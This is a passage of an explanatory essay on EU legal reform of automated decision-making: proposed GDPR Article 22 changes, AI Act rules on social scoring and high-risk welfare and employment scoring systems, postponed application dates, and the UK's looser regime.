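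The June draft's recital on this point gives a troubling example of abuse, a request made with the deliberate intention to "adversely affect and burden public authorities". If a campaign group persuaded thousands of benefit recipients to ask for their fraud scores, the requests would burden the agency even if the recipients had good reason to ask. The agency would have an incentive to treat that burden as evidence of abuse.

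The Commission also wanted to replace the national lists of the kinds of processing that require an impact assessment with a single EU list. Offices in Vienna and Copenhagen, for example, would then use the same list when planning to profile job seekers. The Commission would have adopted the list itself, but the February draft gave that task to the EDPB.

A larger dispute concerned coded records. The Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for a body that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another body can. The proposal was in line with the *SRB* ruling, but would have written the idea into the GDPR's definition of personal data. A research team might then have been able to work on coded register files outside the GDPR.

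The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) opposed this in a joint opinion in February 2026. White reports that the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". EDRi's *analysis GDPR article by article* (2026) also argues that any clarification should come from the EDPB, not the Commission. The Council kept the existing definition and added a separate rule on pseudonymisation.

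### Simplification or deregulation?

The Commission argues that Europe's digital rules have accumulated over the years and now impose unnecessary costs. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the aim as reducing the burden on people, businesses and administrations while maintaining high standards. On Article 22, the Commission argued that clearer wording would give controllers more legal certainty.

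This argument is weak for public bodies. If the new Article 22 merely restated their duties, it would save them little work, because they would still need the same authorising laws and safeguards. The new article would save companies work, but only because the contract exception would cover more decisions, which is a substantive change.

Some business groups think the Council gave up too much. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that governments are retreating from simplification and that the package has taken a step in completely the wrong direction. EDRi welcomed the retreat but still saw serious risks in the rest of the text.

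Since October, AI training has drawn the fiercest criticism. Article 88bis of the Council's position covers the use of legitimate interests as a legal ground for processing personal data to develop and operate AI. The presidency had deleted an earlier version in April because regulators already accepted this ground in suitable cases, and because several governments thought the GDPR should not single out one technology.

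noyb's *AI* (2026), from the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, calls the clause a "digital expropriation" that would let AI companies use personal data with virtually no restrictions. This is probably an overstatement, since Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis and people could still object. noyb's answer is that these protections apply anyway, so the clause adds no real safeguard to balance the new permission.

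The clause would not give a welfare office a legal basis for scoring its clients, because public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks. It could help a private supplier that trains a model on its own data and then sells the model to the office.

*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only after that. In March 2026 the heads of government asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages by the end of the year, a deadline this one will miss. Sources disagree on Germany's vote in the Council. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, while noyb lists Germany among its supporters.

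### The AI Act and social scoring

The AI Act regulates AI systems, whereas Article 22 regulates decisions. An office may have to comply with both, and complying with the AI Act does not give it a legal basis for using personal data.

The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. Poland's points table for job seekers and DUO's fixed risk rules would therefore probably fall outside it, although both profiled people. Fitted models such as AMAS and Cnaf's fraud score are more likely to be covered, but this is not certain because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude some simple statistical methods.

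Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring by public bodies and companies. A banned system evaluates people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and its score leads to unfavourable treatment of at least one of two kinds:

- treatment in a context unrelated to the one in which the data originated
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

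This does not ban every fraud score. In separate guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission gives, as an example of a banned practice, a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts, such as the nationality of someone's spouse or their behaviour on social media. It accepts that an agency may use lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. Cnaf's model, which relies on income, family circumstances and benefit payments, seems to be permitted. Water consumption, which Dutch officials once used to check who lived where, is a harder case because the data come from an unrelated service but do reveal something about the household.

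### When a government score is high-risk

The AI Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on the provider that develops them and the deployer that uses them. An agency that builds its own model can be both. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them.

The annex also has an employment heading, but it covers recruitment and the management of workers, and a score like AMAS is used for neither. It fits better under public services, since the recitals mention protection after the loss of a job. If the score determined who could enter a vocational course, the education and training heading might also apply.

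It is harder to tell whether the high-risk list covers fraud scores. Cnaf could argue that choosing a file for a check neither decides anyone's eligibility nor reclaims any money. Its opponents could reply that the main purpose of the check is to find money to reclaim. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by showing that a listed system performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. The dispute would therefore be about whether the score is on the list.

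If it is, the provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the training data and design the system so that people can oversee it properly. The provider may also use special-category data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The AI Act mentions automation bias. A public body must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and tell people that it uses the system to make or assist with decisions about them.

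Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not solely automated. Suppose an adviser refuses a woman a training place after looking at a high-risk system's score and interviewing her. If the refusal has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Under the GDPR, she might first have to prove that the score was decisive, so Article 86 closes part of the gap left by the Austrian AMAS rulings.

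### Research and testing before use

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. One covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as life2vec and the Dutch models that predicted births. The other covers research, testing and development before a system is put on the market or into service, so an office can test a model on old files without first meeting the duties for high-risk systems. The GDPR still applies to the records.

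The second exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. To test a future high-risk system on real cases outside a regulatory sandbox, the provider generally needs an approved plan and the participants' informed consent. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions. If these rules had covered the Danish child-protection tool, the researchers could not have tried it on the cases of 208 families without telling those families.

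The Danish regulator doubted that job seekers could freely consent to Asta, and the same doubt would apply to a pilot at a job centre. Consent to take part in a test under the AI Act is also separate from the legal basis for processing the data, so an office that obtained consent from every participant might still need a law to authorise the processing.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules for benefits and employment were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them in a separate part of the omnibus package, and this part moved much faster than the GDPR changes. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendment has been in force since July.

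| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030 |

The delay also affects the right to an explanation in Article 86. That article is not in the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. People probably cannot make much use of the right before December 2027. Until then, someone whom a government has scored has to rely mainly on the GDPR, the ban on social scoring and national law.

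### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. When assessing that involvement, the controller must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, a requirement that comes close to the SCHUFA test.

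A British controller can make most significant decisions by computer on nearly any ordinary legal basis, including a public task, as long as it informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An EU benefits office, by contrast, needs a law that authorises the automated decision itself.

Britain keeps the stricter approach for special-category data. If a score uses such data, the controller needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that meets the act's conditions. A British job centre could allocate courses by computer under its general powers, using age, education and work history, provided it complied with equality law. If it added the information on health impairments that AMAS used, the stricter rule would apply.

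The act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could require a serious review of each case or accept a fairly brief one. The act's definition of scientific research is also looser than the Commission's. It covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not.

The British safeguards depend heavily on people being willing to complain. In the Uber case, the Dutch regulator insisted that a human should have looked at each driver's case before Uber blocked the account. But under the British rule, a benefits office could refuse a claim first and review it only if the claimant asked.
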